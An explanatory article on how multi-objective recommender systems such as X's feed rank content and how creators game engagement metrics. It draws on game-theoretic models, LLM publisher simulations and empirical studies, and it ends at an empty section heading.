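# Multi-objective recommender ranking and its resistance to metric gaming

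## How feeds are ranked and what gaming a metric means

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a much larger stock and ranks them. Shops, hotel booking sites, music services and news apps use such systems, and on social media they largely determine who sees a person's posts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* explains. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) describes almost thirty years of research mainly on predicting more accurately which items are relevant to which user.

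A platform cannot record relevance directly, but it can count clicks, seconds watched, comments and shares. Such a count or rate becomes an engagement metric when someone uses it to judge or rank content. Social media companies tune their feeds to increase session length, engagement and return visits, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, because these numbers indicate attention they can sell to advertisers.

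Creators (anyone who supplies ranked content, including hobbyists, newspapers, shops and political parties) can see many of the counts used in ranking. They learn what ranks well and produce more of it, which sometimes improves the content but sometimes only raises the counts. Multi-objective ranking, which orders items by two or more measures or goals, might help if creators find it harder to inflate several numbers than one.

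### One request, from candidates to feed

X (formerly Twitter) published working code and weights for its "For You" feed in August 2026, which makes its system a convenient example. The figures below come from two outside readings of that code: Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code. Their main numbers match.

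When a user opens the app, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Engineers call this step retrieval, and any post it misses never gets a score.

Next, a model makes about sixty predictions about how this viewer will respond to each candidate post, including the chance that the viewer will like it, reply, repost, copy the link, mute the author or report it, and how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. A signal is any measured or predicted quantity that enters the ranking score. The model scores each candidate separately, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* noted of an earlier release.

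A rule then turns the predictions into one number. X describes its final score as a weighted combination of the predictions, and the usual form is the weighted sum:

$$S(u,x) = w_1\,p_1(u,x) + w_2\,p_2(u,x) + \dots + w_n\,p_n(u,x)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $x$ the item, $p_k$ the prediction for behaviour $k$, and $w_k$ the fixed weight on that behaviour. In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish a formula of this form, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*.

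X then adjusts the summed scores. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in the feed by 0.625 and of the third by about 0.44, and cuts the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by a quarter. It also spreads similar posts apart and may move one little-seen post from a small account up to around position 15. X keeps 50 posts, removes some through visibility checks, and shows 35.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take a given action. In the August code, a like carried a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Because the weights apply to predicted chances, and a report is on average more than a thousand times rarer than a like, people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it. The like term adds 0.025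 and the report term subtracts about 0.009. A weight therefore reflects both how much the platform cares about a behaviour and how common that behaviour is, so nobody can infer a platform's values from the weights alone. The weights also change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unverified reading of a later release by a user, Mick, puts the weight on "not interested" at −55.72, against −43.2 in August.

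Rankers can also use signals that aren't predictions of behaviour. The simple ranker in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) takes a weighted sum of six features, with a weight of 0.28 on how recent a post is, 0.25 on whether the user follows its creator, and smaller weights on past interactions and shared topics. How much a creator gains from a higher score depends on how the feed converts score into audience. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) models how posts spread on X and makes exposure proportional to score, so a post with twice the median score gets twice as many showings as a post with the median score, up to a cap of 50,000. Exposure rises less smoothly in real feeds, since a small gain in score can move a post above several others or above none.

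### Two posts, scored twice

Suppose a feed has to order two invented videos about tap water. Post A has the headline "What they found in your tap water" and takes a while to admit that they found nothing unusual. Post B is a plainly titled walk through a city's test results. The model makes these predictions for each showing, counting people who scroll past as zero seconds watched:

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a like | Expected seconds watched | Score on clicks alone | Score on three signals |
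|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.12 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

On clicks alone, A ranks well above B. The last column uses a weight of 1 on clicks, 2 on likes and 0.01 on each second of watch time. With these weights, A scores 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.40 and B scores 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.52, so B ranks first.

The extra signals move B above A, the bait, only if their weights are suitable. With the other two weights held fixed, B overtakes A when the weight on watch time exceeds 0.005 per second. At 0.001 per second, A still leads by 0.346 to 0.25, so the feed puts the bait on top even though it ranks on three signals.

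A's creator then responds by stretching the opening, so that each person who clicks stays for 80 seconds instead of 20. Expected watch time per showing rises from 6 seconds to 24, and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.58. A is back in first place, although viewers learn no more about water than before. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* raises the same worry about X's October 2026 move towards predicted reading time, because a deliberately suspenseful story might hold attention as well as a useful explanation does.

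A ranking can pick the better of two fixed posts and still leave the creator of the worse one with an incentive to game the metric, so evidence that a ranking selects better posts doesn't show that it reduces gaming. Evidence of either effect may also come from a model or an old data set rather than from a platform where creators could respond to the ranking.

### What "multi-objective" covers

"Multi-objective" has at least three uses. In the narrowest, it means that a ranking system uses many signals, such as X's sixty predictions, which could all serve a single aim like keeping people on the app.

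Jannach and Abdollahpouri use the term more widely, for any system that balances more than one optimisation goal. The goals may be qualities of the list, such as accuracy, diversity and novelty, or results that arrive at different times. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) describes a news site where clickbait headlines raise click rates now, but disappointed readers may stop trusting the recommendations later. Revenue and customer retention can conflict in the same way when a hotel site promotes discounted rooms. User satisfaction is another goal, though a platform has to infer it from surveys or behaviour. A platform can also pursue a goal without making it a term in the sum, as X does for diversity when it lowers repeated authors' scores afterwards.

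The third use concerns stakeholders. In Jannach's hotel site example, the traveller wants a suitable room, the property owner wants to be seen, and the platform wants its commission, perhaps on a slightly more expensive hotel. The platform may also have to give every property enough exposure to keep owners from leaving. The ranking should serve owners' interests, but owners are also creators with a motive to game it.

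Each kind of objective affects gaming differently. Adding another predicted behaviour gives creators one more number to work on, and whether this makes gaming harder depends on how hard that number is to change. A diversity rule limits what a creator gains by repeating any one trick in a short period. Guaranteeing every supplier a minimum exposure makes audience size depend less on score, which reduces the reward for gaming but also the reward for improving.

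Jannach and Abdollahpouri point out that most academic work on these trade-offs uses historical data, without live users. Such studies can't observe how creators would respond to a new ranking, for example by rewriting their headlines.

### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Gaming is effort that raises an item's score without raising its value to users, whereas improvement raises the score by raising the value. For example, a creator can get more clicks by rewriting a vague title so that interested people recognise the video, which saves them time. Cutting the answer out of the title also gets more clicks, but it wastes users' time. Many real edits do some of both. Because the click rate rises in either case, telling gaming from improvement requires evidence of value from outside the metric, such as what users say on reflection about what they watched.

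The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Goodhart's law has since become a general warning about using measures as targets. Its adversarial form concerns people who respond to the measure for their own purposes. Before a platform ranks by a metric $M$, items with a high $M$ tend to have a high value $V$, which is why the platform chose $M$. Once rank depends on $M$, creators who raise it gain audience and money. A creator who cares only about audience will raise $M$ through better work or through tricks, whichever takes less effort. When tricks take less effort, $M$ rises but $V$ does not. Because the feed selects the items with the highest $M$, it is likely to include items that were gamed.

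Rankings also go wrong when no one is gaming them. Predictions contain error, and the item with the highest predicted score often owes its place partly to an error in its favour. Better data reduce that problem but do much less to prevent gaming, because even a model that predicts watch time perfectly will include the time people spend sitting through A's stretched opening.

### Who does the gaming

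*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) argues that the value users get from a recommender depends on what creators decide to make, and that creators, who have their own costs and incentives, are likely to behave more strategically than users. Creators game a metric by changing the item, for example by writing a cliffhanger or asking for replies they have no interest in reading. Where a platform shares revenue, they have a financial motive to do this. X uses its Grok AI system to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026).

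Operators of fake engagement use bots, paid accounts or coordinated groups to click, rate, order or comment, without changing the item itself. In a formula like X's, a thousand bought likes add nothing directly to an item's score, because the formula sums predictions about one viewer and doesn't include engagement totals. Bought likes could still affect which items are considered for ranking. The ranker in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* draws some of its candidates from a pool of globally popular posts, and bought popularity might get an item into a similar pool. Fake engagement can also end up in the data from which a model learns.

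Ordinary users who act together are harder to classify. Fans who replay a song to push it up a chart are real people and may love the song. People can also report a rival's post together to lower its score, which affects the order of the feed in the same way as raising the score of their own. Antipov relays X's explanation that a report mainly affects recommendations to people with similar habits, and counts for ranking only if the person who reported the post saw it through the home feed. Reports from people who followed a link in a group chat should therefore have little effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is rightly more cautious, noting that coordinated reports could still affect model training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

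A defence against one of these groups may do nothing about the others. For example, removing bots does not stop a verified creator from using cliffhangers.

### What "resistant to gaming" could mean

Someone who calls a ranking resistant may have any of several quantities in mind, and they can move in opposite directions.

The cost of gaining a rank is the least money, work or risk of a ban that a creator or an attacker must accept to move an item to a higher position. Before its creator reacted, post A trailed B by 0.12. The creator could close that gap by holding each clicker for 60 seconds instead of 20, by raising the chance of a like from 2% to 8%, or by raising the chance of a click from 30% to 40%, since the new clickers also add watch time. The cost depends only on whichever of these is easiest to achieve. Researchers can estimate it by attacking a copy of the ranker or by using the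 prices that sellers of fake engagement charge.

Effort spent on gaming is the total across all creators. A laboratory experiment can record it because the experimenter sees how participants divide their effort, but on a live platform most of it is invisible. The total does not necessarily fall when a rank takes more effort to reach. If a point of score takes twice as many hours to fake, the wasted effort doubles if everyone still competes for it and stays the same if half the creators give up.

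A platform could instead label gamed items and measure their share of what it shows, preferably weighted by how many people see each one. Mick reports that X labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was switched on. Such labels make it possible to measure the share of gamed items, but that share may fall only because creators have found wording the labelling system misses.

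The value users lose to gaming is the difference between what they would have got from the feed without it and what they get with it. This loss can be very different from the share of items that are gamed. A feed where every post ends by asking for followers is full of gaming but may be only slightly worse. One post promoting a false cure barely changes the share, but it can do serious harm if it reaches a million people. The loss should also include the better work creators would have done with the time they spent on gaming.

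Nobody observes the feed without gaming, so this last measure needs an estimate of value and a comparison. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) shows how one might build the estimate. It ranked web links that people had shared on Facebook in 2017 under several sets of weights and compared the total user value of the top links. It estimated value by multiplying the observed count of each behaviour by that behaviour's value-faithfulness, meaning how well the behaviour separates items that users value on reflection from items they do not. This method can be used to distinguish good weights from bad ones on existing links. However, the value estimate depends on engagement counts, so a burst of fake likes would increase it until the estimated worth of a like was updated. The paper also compared the amount of misinformation and the quality of the linked domains, which can provide some check that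 does not rely on those counts. But the links were from 2017, and their publishers had no chance to respond to any of the weights.

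## How a single engagement metric gets exploited

Creators on a live platform adapt constantly, unlike in a test on old links. They look at which items did well, guess what those items have in common, and build it into whatever they make next. The ranker then selects from these new items, and creators study the ones that do well. The feed can change a great deal this way even if the ranking rule stays the same.

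### Copying the winner

Researchers have studied this loop most closely in web search, where they can run contests under a ranking rule they choose. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) describes contests in which each student gets a search query and a starting text, then rewrites the text every round to move it up the ranking. Students can see their rivals' texts and rankings, but not the ranking rule. Losers tend to copy from the winner. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the same habit in contests among people, among automated agents, and between people and agents.

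People can exploit a ranking rule without understanding it by copying text that ranked well. If they copy enough of it, they will probably include whatever the ranker rewarded. This works only while the rule stays the same, because a changed rule may no longer reward the same features.

A single metric also makes a creator's experiments easy to interpret. If a feed ranks on clicks and one title gets more clicks than another, the creator knows which to use. If the feed also counts watch time, the same result is weaker evidence, because the title with more clicks may have attracted people who left immediately. When a platform replaces one metric with another, as YouTube did when it moved from views to watch time, creators have to learn what raises the new metric, but they can find out with the same kind of experiment.

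Student contests are slow, and nobody can rerun them under a different rule. Mordo and colleagues therefore built a simulator in which large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text) act as the publishers. In each game, four or five LLMs rewrite their texts for 30 rounds. The texts grew more alike, as the students' had. In games with Gemma, a Google model, only about half of the five texts in a ranking were distinct by the end.

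The copying did little visible harm to quality. Three crowd workers judged each text in a sample of top-ranked texts. In the games that the researchers compared with the student contest, an average of 2.3 to 2.7 of the three workers called a text valid, rather than spam or stuffed with keywords, with no clear trend over the rounds. When the researchers told the models not to copy, quality and relevance were lower in most rounds, so copying may have spread good answers as well as tricks. Publishers in these contests converged on texts that the rankers scored highly. Whether that counts as gaming depends on how closely a ranker's scores match what searchers want. These rankers scored texts on how well they matched the query, which is fairly close to what a searcher wants.

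Automated publishers get much better at this with practice. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) ran practice contests on 450 queries and trained small language models to write more like the highest-ranked text from each round and less like the lowest-ranked. Training used only the order of the texts, not their scores. In contests between five publishers, where chance gives a win rate of 20%, the best trained agent won 60% of rounds against agents built on other models and 75% against untrained copies of its own model. Much of the skill lay in responding to competitors, since an agent that had practised without rivals, learning only which edits the ranker preferred, won 29% against the agents built on other models.

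Some of the agent's skill carried over to rankers it had not trained on. After training on the ranker Contriever, it won between 44% and 58% of rounds under three others, but training on another ranker, E5, gave only 27% to 29%. A creator who has learned to do well under one ranker may therefore have an advantage under another, even if the platform keeps its ranking rule secret.

Bots can compete with people even without such training. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) entered prompted models in contests against students and reports that the best of these models had an advantage. But all these agents wrote short passages for rankers that compare text with a query. No users clicked, watched or gave up, so the contests don't show how an engagement metric usually goes wrong.

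### Quality and tricks in equilibrium

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, formalize Goodhart's law by writing the metric as $M = V + \xi$, where $V$ is value and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. They ask what happens to $V$ when someone selects only items with a very high $M$. If $V$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves and $V$ varies more, the average value of the selected items keeps rising as the cutoff rises. For example, if $V$ has a variance of 2 and an independent $\xi$ has a variance of 1, items above a high cutoff $m$ have an average value of about two-thirds of $m$.

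If $\xi$ can take rare but enormous values, however, most items at the very top rank there because of $\xi$. In one case that the paper constructs, their average value falls towards the lowest possible. The mathematics assumes that nobody manipulates the metric. Creators who game it produce large values of $\xi$ on purpose, so the size of the discrepancy depends on what the platform rewards.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who make that choice. Each of at least two creators makes one item and decides how much quality $q$ and how many tricks $g$ to put into it. In the simplest version,

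$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma g, \qquad \text{utility} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha$$

Here $\gamma < 1$ is the cost of tricks relative to quality, $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, and $\alpha$ is the utility a user gets from an item made with no effort. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement among those that give the user at least zero utility. If there are none, the user leaves. A creator gains 1 if their item is shown and incurs the cost whether or not it is.

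Suppose that all users have $t = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, so they tolerate up to $q + 1$ units of tricks in an item of quality $q$. An item with no quality can contain 1 unit of tricks without driving users away, but an item with 1.5 units needs a quality of 0.5. Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators add quality only when users won't tolerate more tricks without it. Items with higher quality therefore also contain more tricks. When users differ in tolerance, the paper proves this only for items aimed at the same kind of user.

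Both creators pay but only one gets shown, so neither can settle on a fixed effort, because the other would beat it by spending slightly more. The model's equilibrium (a state in which no creator gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs) has each creator choosing an effort at random. With two creators, every total cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The following averages come from applying the paper's formulas to this case:

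| How the platform ranks | Quality of the item shown | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free ($\gamma = 0$) | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.003 |
| By engagement, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Making tricks more expensive lowers the average quality that users consume. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator will spend more than 1. When tricks are free, every creator uses as many as users will tolerate, so nobody gains an edge from them and all spending goes into quality. When tricks cost something, creators still need them to keep up with their rivals, which leaves less to spend on quality.

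Immorlica and colleagues conclude from this that publishing the metric could raise the quality of the content users consume, because creators would no longer have to spend effort finding out how to game it. They suggest that Twitter's release of its algorithm may have had this effect.

The argument for transparency holds for quality in the narrow sense of how much work went into an item, but in this example it doesn't hold for what users get from the feed, as the last column of the table shows. When tricks take no effort, users consume the most quality but get nothing out of it, because creators add tricks until the harm cancels the benefit of the quality. When tricks take half as much effort as quality, users see much lower quality but are slightly better off. The case for the opposite policy, keeping creators unsure of the weights, comes from other models.

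The argument is weaker still when users differ in how much they tolerate tricks. Suppose there are $N$ groups with widely separated tolerances. Tricks that suit a tolerant group drive less tolerant groups away, so a creator has to aim at one group. That limits the creator to about $1/N$ of the audience and makes only about $1/N$ as much effort worthwhile. The paper constructs such a case, with tricks that take no effort, in which the average quality consumed is at most $1/N$ under engagement ranking (0.1 with ten groups) but still 2/3 under quality ranking.

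The same splitting explains how ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, even though it produces far more in the table, where all users are alike. With many groups, engagement ranking leaves hardly any quality to generate engagement, and tricks can't make up the difference if most users have little patience for them. Under quality ranking, the two creators still compete for every user. Immorlica and colleagues prove the reversal only for a large number of groups and one set of tolerances chosen for the purpose, although their numerical estimates suggest that two groups are enough. The proof shows that the reversal can happen but gives little indication of how often it would. They suggest approximating quality ranking in practice by asking some users what they thought of the content.

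Random recommendation does better for users than engagement ranking in the table because it gives creators no reason to add effort or tricks. Users get an effortless item without tricks, which is worth 1 to them. If effortless items were worth nothing ($\alpha \le 0$), both methods would leave users with zero. With two kinds of user, either method can be better for users.

Even so, random feeds are not a good idea. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers an algorithm that shows viewers items from their favourite category regardless of quality. Creators then have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. Showing only items above a minimum quality restores the effort, provided the platform can identify them.

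Immorlica and colleagues tested one of their predictions, that quality and tricks rise together, using a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They used the number of likes as a proxy for quality and the reader's rating of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, as a proxy for tricks. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the two tend to rise together, was 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. Among non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

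The paper suggests that readers may have used the anger scale differently, which would weaken the correlation. The proxy measures are a bigger problem, because likes are themselves an engagement metric and the model assumes that tricks raise engagement. Angry tweets would therefore collect more likes even if nobody had put extra work into them. The paper also reports positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, which the model can't explain. The data are consistent with the prediction, but a simpler explanation fits them equally well.

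### Twenty rounds against a fixed ranker

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranking success and quality diverge as creators adapt, using language models to play every role. The documents came from six domains: retail, video games, books, web questions, news and debate. Each domain had 20 queries, with 5 to 10 documents competing on each.

In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the average gives the final ranking. A simple statistical classifier then compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, number of paragraphs and density of citations, and picks the five that best distinguish the winners. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to bring them closer to the winners on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts. Every fifth round,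 Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Using models from three different families reduces the risk of a judge favouring its own writing. The main experiment ran for 20 rounds and was repeated with five random seeds.

The ranker never changed, and its preferences were easy to find. Given one winner and one loser, the classifier scored the winner higher 81% to 93% of the time at the start, depending on the domain, and 88% to 94% of the time at the end. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because each domain had only 100 to 200 documents and a classifier with 25 features can fit chance patterns in a set that small.

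The main measure is alignment, the rank correlation between how closely a document resembles the winners on the five chosen features and how highly the judge rates it.

| Domain | Alignment, start | Alignment, round 20 | Change | Quality, start | Quality, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
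| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment, or how well a document's resemblance to the winners indicated its quality, fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. It was weak even at the start, when the highest alignment was only 0.2. Quality itself changed less consistently, rising in retail, barely moving in news and debate, and falling slightly in the other domains, most noticeably in books.

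Readers could be worse off even where the documents' scores held up. Gao and colleagues also had the ranker write an answer to each query from the current documents. For web questions, the share of key points these answers covered fell by about 15 percentage points over the 20 rounds. The corresponding measures in the other domains changed by at most about 3 points.

Repeated rewriting might weaken alignment whatever the target, so the researchers reran three domains with randomly chosen targets. Alignment then changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, against −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. The retail comparison is the most convincing because both versions started at about 0.1. In debate, the random version started at 0.009, so it had almost no alignment to lose. The decline was also uneven. In news, alignment rose above its starting level to 0.191 in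 round 15, then ended at 0.060. In retail, it had almost vanished by round 5 and then partly recovered. The size of the drop therefore depends considerably on when the simulation stops.

Although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization, the documents barely grew more alike. Average similarity between documents on the same query changed by 0.014 or less in every domain. In the search contests, where texts clearly converged, publishers could see a winner's text and copy whole sentences from it. The rewriter in CHASE got five target numbers and general advice such as breaking the text into more paragraphs, which a creator can follow and still write about something different from a competitor.

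Gao and colleagues checked for some of the obvious weaknesses. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4% of them, too little to explain the results. Three people's ratings of 60 documents agreed moderately with the judge's (correlation 0.58). The simulation's design is a bigger limitation. It tested only one ranker, which never learned from what was happening, and the simulated creators got clean information immediately. The ranker also relied on a language model's scoring of each text, not on clicks or watch time. CHASE is therefore evidence about adaptation to a fixed target in general, not about any specific engagement metric.

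### From individual creators to the whole supply

Gaming can hurt users by making good items harder to find, even if the items themselves get no worse. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models a platform that tries out each new video on a few viewers and moves those that pass a bar into larger pools. The trial captures how people react to the cover and the first three seconds, but not to the substance. If new content grows threefold and all the added mass-produced videos just pass the bar, good content makes up only about 7% of the top pool. The figure depends on the toy model's assumptions, but it shows why cheap production matters so much when a platform admits everything above a fixed score.

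Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a similar argument about misinformation. Ranking gives some messages more reach, people who post learn which ones spread, and the overall supply of messages gradually changes. He thinks this helps explain why experiments have produced conflicting results. Researchers who altered Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election found no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X did shift some opinions. Experiments like these change some users' feeds but leave the supply of posts unchanged, so they could find no effect on beliefs even if years of ranking had changed what people write. But his article is a commentary, and showing that the supply has shifted this way would take data on posts over time.

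Some creators say they behave like the publishers in the simulations. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which creators describe making provocative or controversial posts because they think the algorithm favours such posts. Some also believe toxic comments help a post spread. These accounts show what creators believe about a ranker, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Adapting can also take a lot of work without involving much deception, as one creator's experience illustrates. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer with about 2,500 Instagram followers describes learning to edit video, buying microphones, testing voice-overs and split screens, and setting videos to trending audio. She refuses to write clickbait. One video that took her a few hours had 788 views after more than a week, and she complains that each platform favors different content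 and keeps changing what it favors.

X's ranking seems to have rewarded provocative posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American users, whose feeds were more likely to amplify posts that clashed with their stated values. Replies made up less than 7% of interactions but counted heavily in the ranking, and people often reply because they are angry. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted that angry replies had led people to see more of such posts, and said that X had since changed how it treats replies. The study followed readers, so it doesn't show whether people had noticed the reward and begun writing posts to earn it.

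In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) found that engagement rewards don't always change what people post. They analysed more than 3.4 million tweets from US congressional candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment earned much more engagement than tweets on the economy or health care. Candidates still wrote mostly about the issues that voters said were important, and those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to bring them up. One reason may be that the gains shrink as a candidate returns to the same subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stick to voters' priorities because they have to answer to voters.

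The people with the strongest motive to game a feed are creators who live on advertising revenue, and the result may not apply to them because they don't answer to voters. It also covers only the topics candidates wrote about, so candidates could have learned to sound angrier while still writing about the economy and health care.

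## What a weighted sum of signals does to gaming

A creator ranked on one metric only has to decide how much effort to put into raising it. When the score is a weighted sum of several signals, the creator also has to decide how to divide that effort among them, and the weights affect that decision. Economists studied much the same problem decades ago in employees whose jobs consist of several tasks.

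### Dividing effort between tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills the tests cover. The opponents were describing effort substitution, which occurs when a reward for one task draws effort away from others that compete for the same time and attention.

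In the model, a worker chooses an effort $t_i$ for each task $i$, at a total personal cost $C$. The employer sees a noisy measure of each effort and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha_i$ per measured unit. The worker keeps adding effort to a task until a little more of it would cost as much as it pays:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}$$

If effort on one task doesn't make another harder or easier, and the errors in the measures are unrelated, the employer can set the pay rate for each task separately. The rate should be higher for tasks that the employer can measure precisely and on which workers respond strongly to pay.

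The rates can't be set separately when the tasks compete for the same hours. Suppose tests measure basic skills perfectly and nothing measures higher-order thinking. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. Let $C_{22}$ be how fast the cost of an extra hour on thinking rises with the hours already spent on it, and $C_{12}$ how fast it rises with the hours spent on basic skills. If teachers do some of both even without a bonus, the best rate for basic skills is

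$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

If an extra unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 and $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, the best rate is only 0.5. If an hour on one task replaces an hour on the other, $C_{12}$ equals $C_{22}$ and the best rate is zero, so the school should pay a fixed salary. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best rate is above 1.

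An employer can get more of a task by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second works. No signal in a feed records whether a creator checked a fact, but a lower weight on clicks reduces the reward for spending that time on the title instead. Adding likes to the score doesn't encourage fact-checking unless checked posts get more likes.

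Unlike these workers, creators compete for places in a feed, so one creator's gain is another's loss. Most of the work Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss is also useful to the employer, although their framework can include a worker who manipulates the measure, such as by adjusting accounting figures.

### Two creators and one user

*Choosing the Right Weights*, by Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg, models competition between creators under a weighted sum. Two creators each have one item, and the user values one item more than the other. For every behaviour $j$, such as a click or a like, the platform makes a prediction about each item:

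$$y_j = v + b_j + \xi_j + e_j$$

Here $v$ is what the item is worth to the user on reflection. The bias $b_j$ covers other reasons for the behaviour, such as a title that makes people curious. The noise $\xi_j$ is normally distributed prediction error from limited data, with variance $\Sigma_{jj}$. The creator's effort to raise this behaviour is $e_j$. Effort increases the prediction but leaves $v$ unchanged, so all of it is gaming.

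The model measures a behaviour's value-faithfulness, $VF_j$, as the difference between the two items in $v + b_j$. Gaming costs a creator

$$c(e) = \tfrac12\left(A_1e_1^2 + A_2e_2^2 + \dots + A_ke_k^2\right)$$

where $A_j$ is the strategy-robustness of signal $j$. Costs are quadratic, so doubling the effort on a signal quadruples its cost. The platform ranks the items by the weighted sum $w\cdot y$, and ranking first is worth 1 to a creator.

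To see how much creators will game, start with the margin between the two scores. Before noise, the better item leads by

$$D = w\cdot VF + w\cdot e - w\cdot e'$$

where $e$ is the gaming effort behind the better item and $e'$ the effort behind the other. The better item ranks first unless noise reverses this lead. The difference between the two noise terms follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance $2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w$. If $F$ is its cumulative distribution, the better item ranks first with probability $F(D)$.

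A little more effort on signal $j$ raises a creator's score by $w_j$ times as much, and it raises the chance of ranking first by that amount times $f(D)$, the height of the bell curve at $D$. The extra effort costs $A_je_j$ per unit. Creators therefore stop where

$$f(D)\,w_j = A_j e_j$$

Both creators face this same equation. Each point of score moves the margin by one point whoever gains it, so $f(D)$ is the same for both, and the model also gives them the same costs. They choose equal efforts, which cancel out of $D$ and leave $w\cdot VF$. The equilibrium effort is

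$$e^* = f(w\cdot VF)\,A^{-1}w$$

which means that the effort on signal $j$ is $f(w\cdot VF)\,w_j/A_j$. Creators put more effort into a signal when its weight is higher and less when it costs more to game.

### What cancels and what does not

Because both creators put equal effort into gaming, the better item ranks first just as often as it would if nobody gamed. But neither creator can safely stop, because whoever stopped alone would rank first less often. Both therefore spend effort on gaming that makes no difference to the user.

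This gives users and creators different ideal weights. For users, the best weight on each signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its noise variance, with or without gaming. How easy a signal is to game plays no part. Creators share a fixed prize, so the best weights for them as a group are those that minimise the cost each one wastes:

$$c(e^*) = \tfrac12\, f(w\cdot VF)^2\left(\frac{w_1^2}{A_1} + \dots + \frac{w_k^2}{A_k}\right)$$

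Waste falls when signals are harder to game. It also falls when they track value more closely, because the better item then has a larger lead and a small boost is less likely to change the order. More noise can raise or lower waste. When noise is very high, ranking is nearly random and gaming hardly improves anyone's chances. The formula also implies that a slight boost almost never changes who ranks first when noise is very low.

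The model is close to the tournaments in Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), which showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying them by output if the workers are indifferent to risk. A feed gives creators the same strong incentive, but they win by gaming rather than by the useful work that wins a tournament in a firm.

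### Working through two signals

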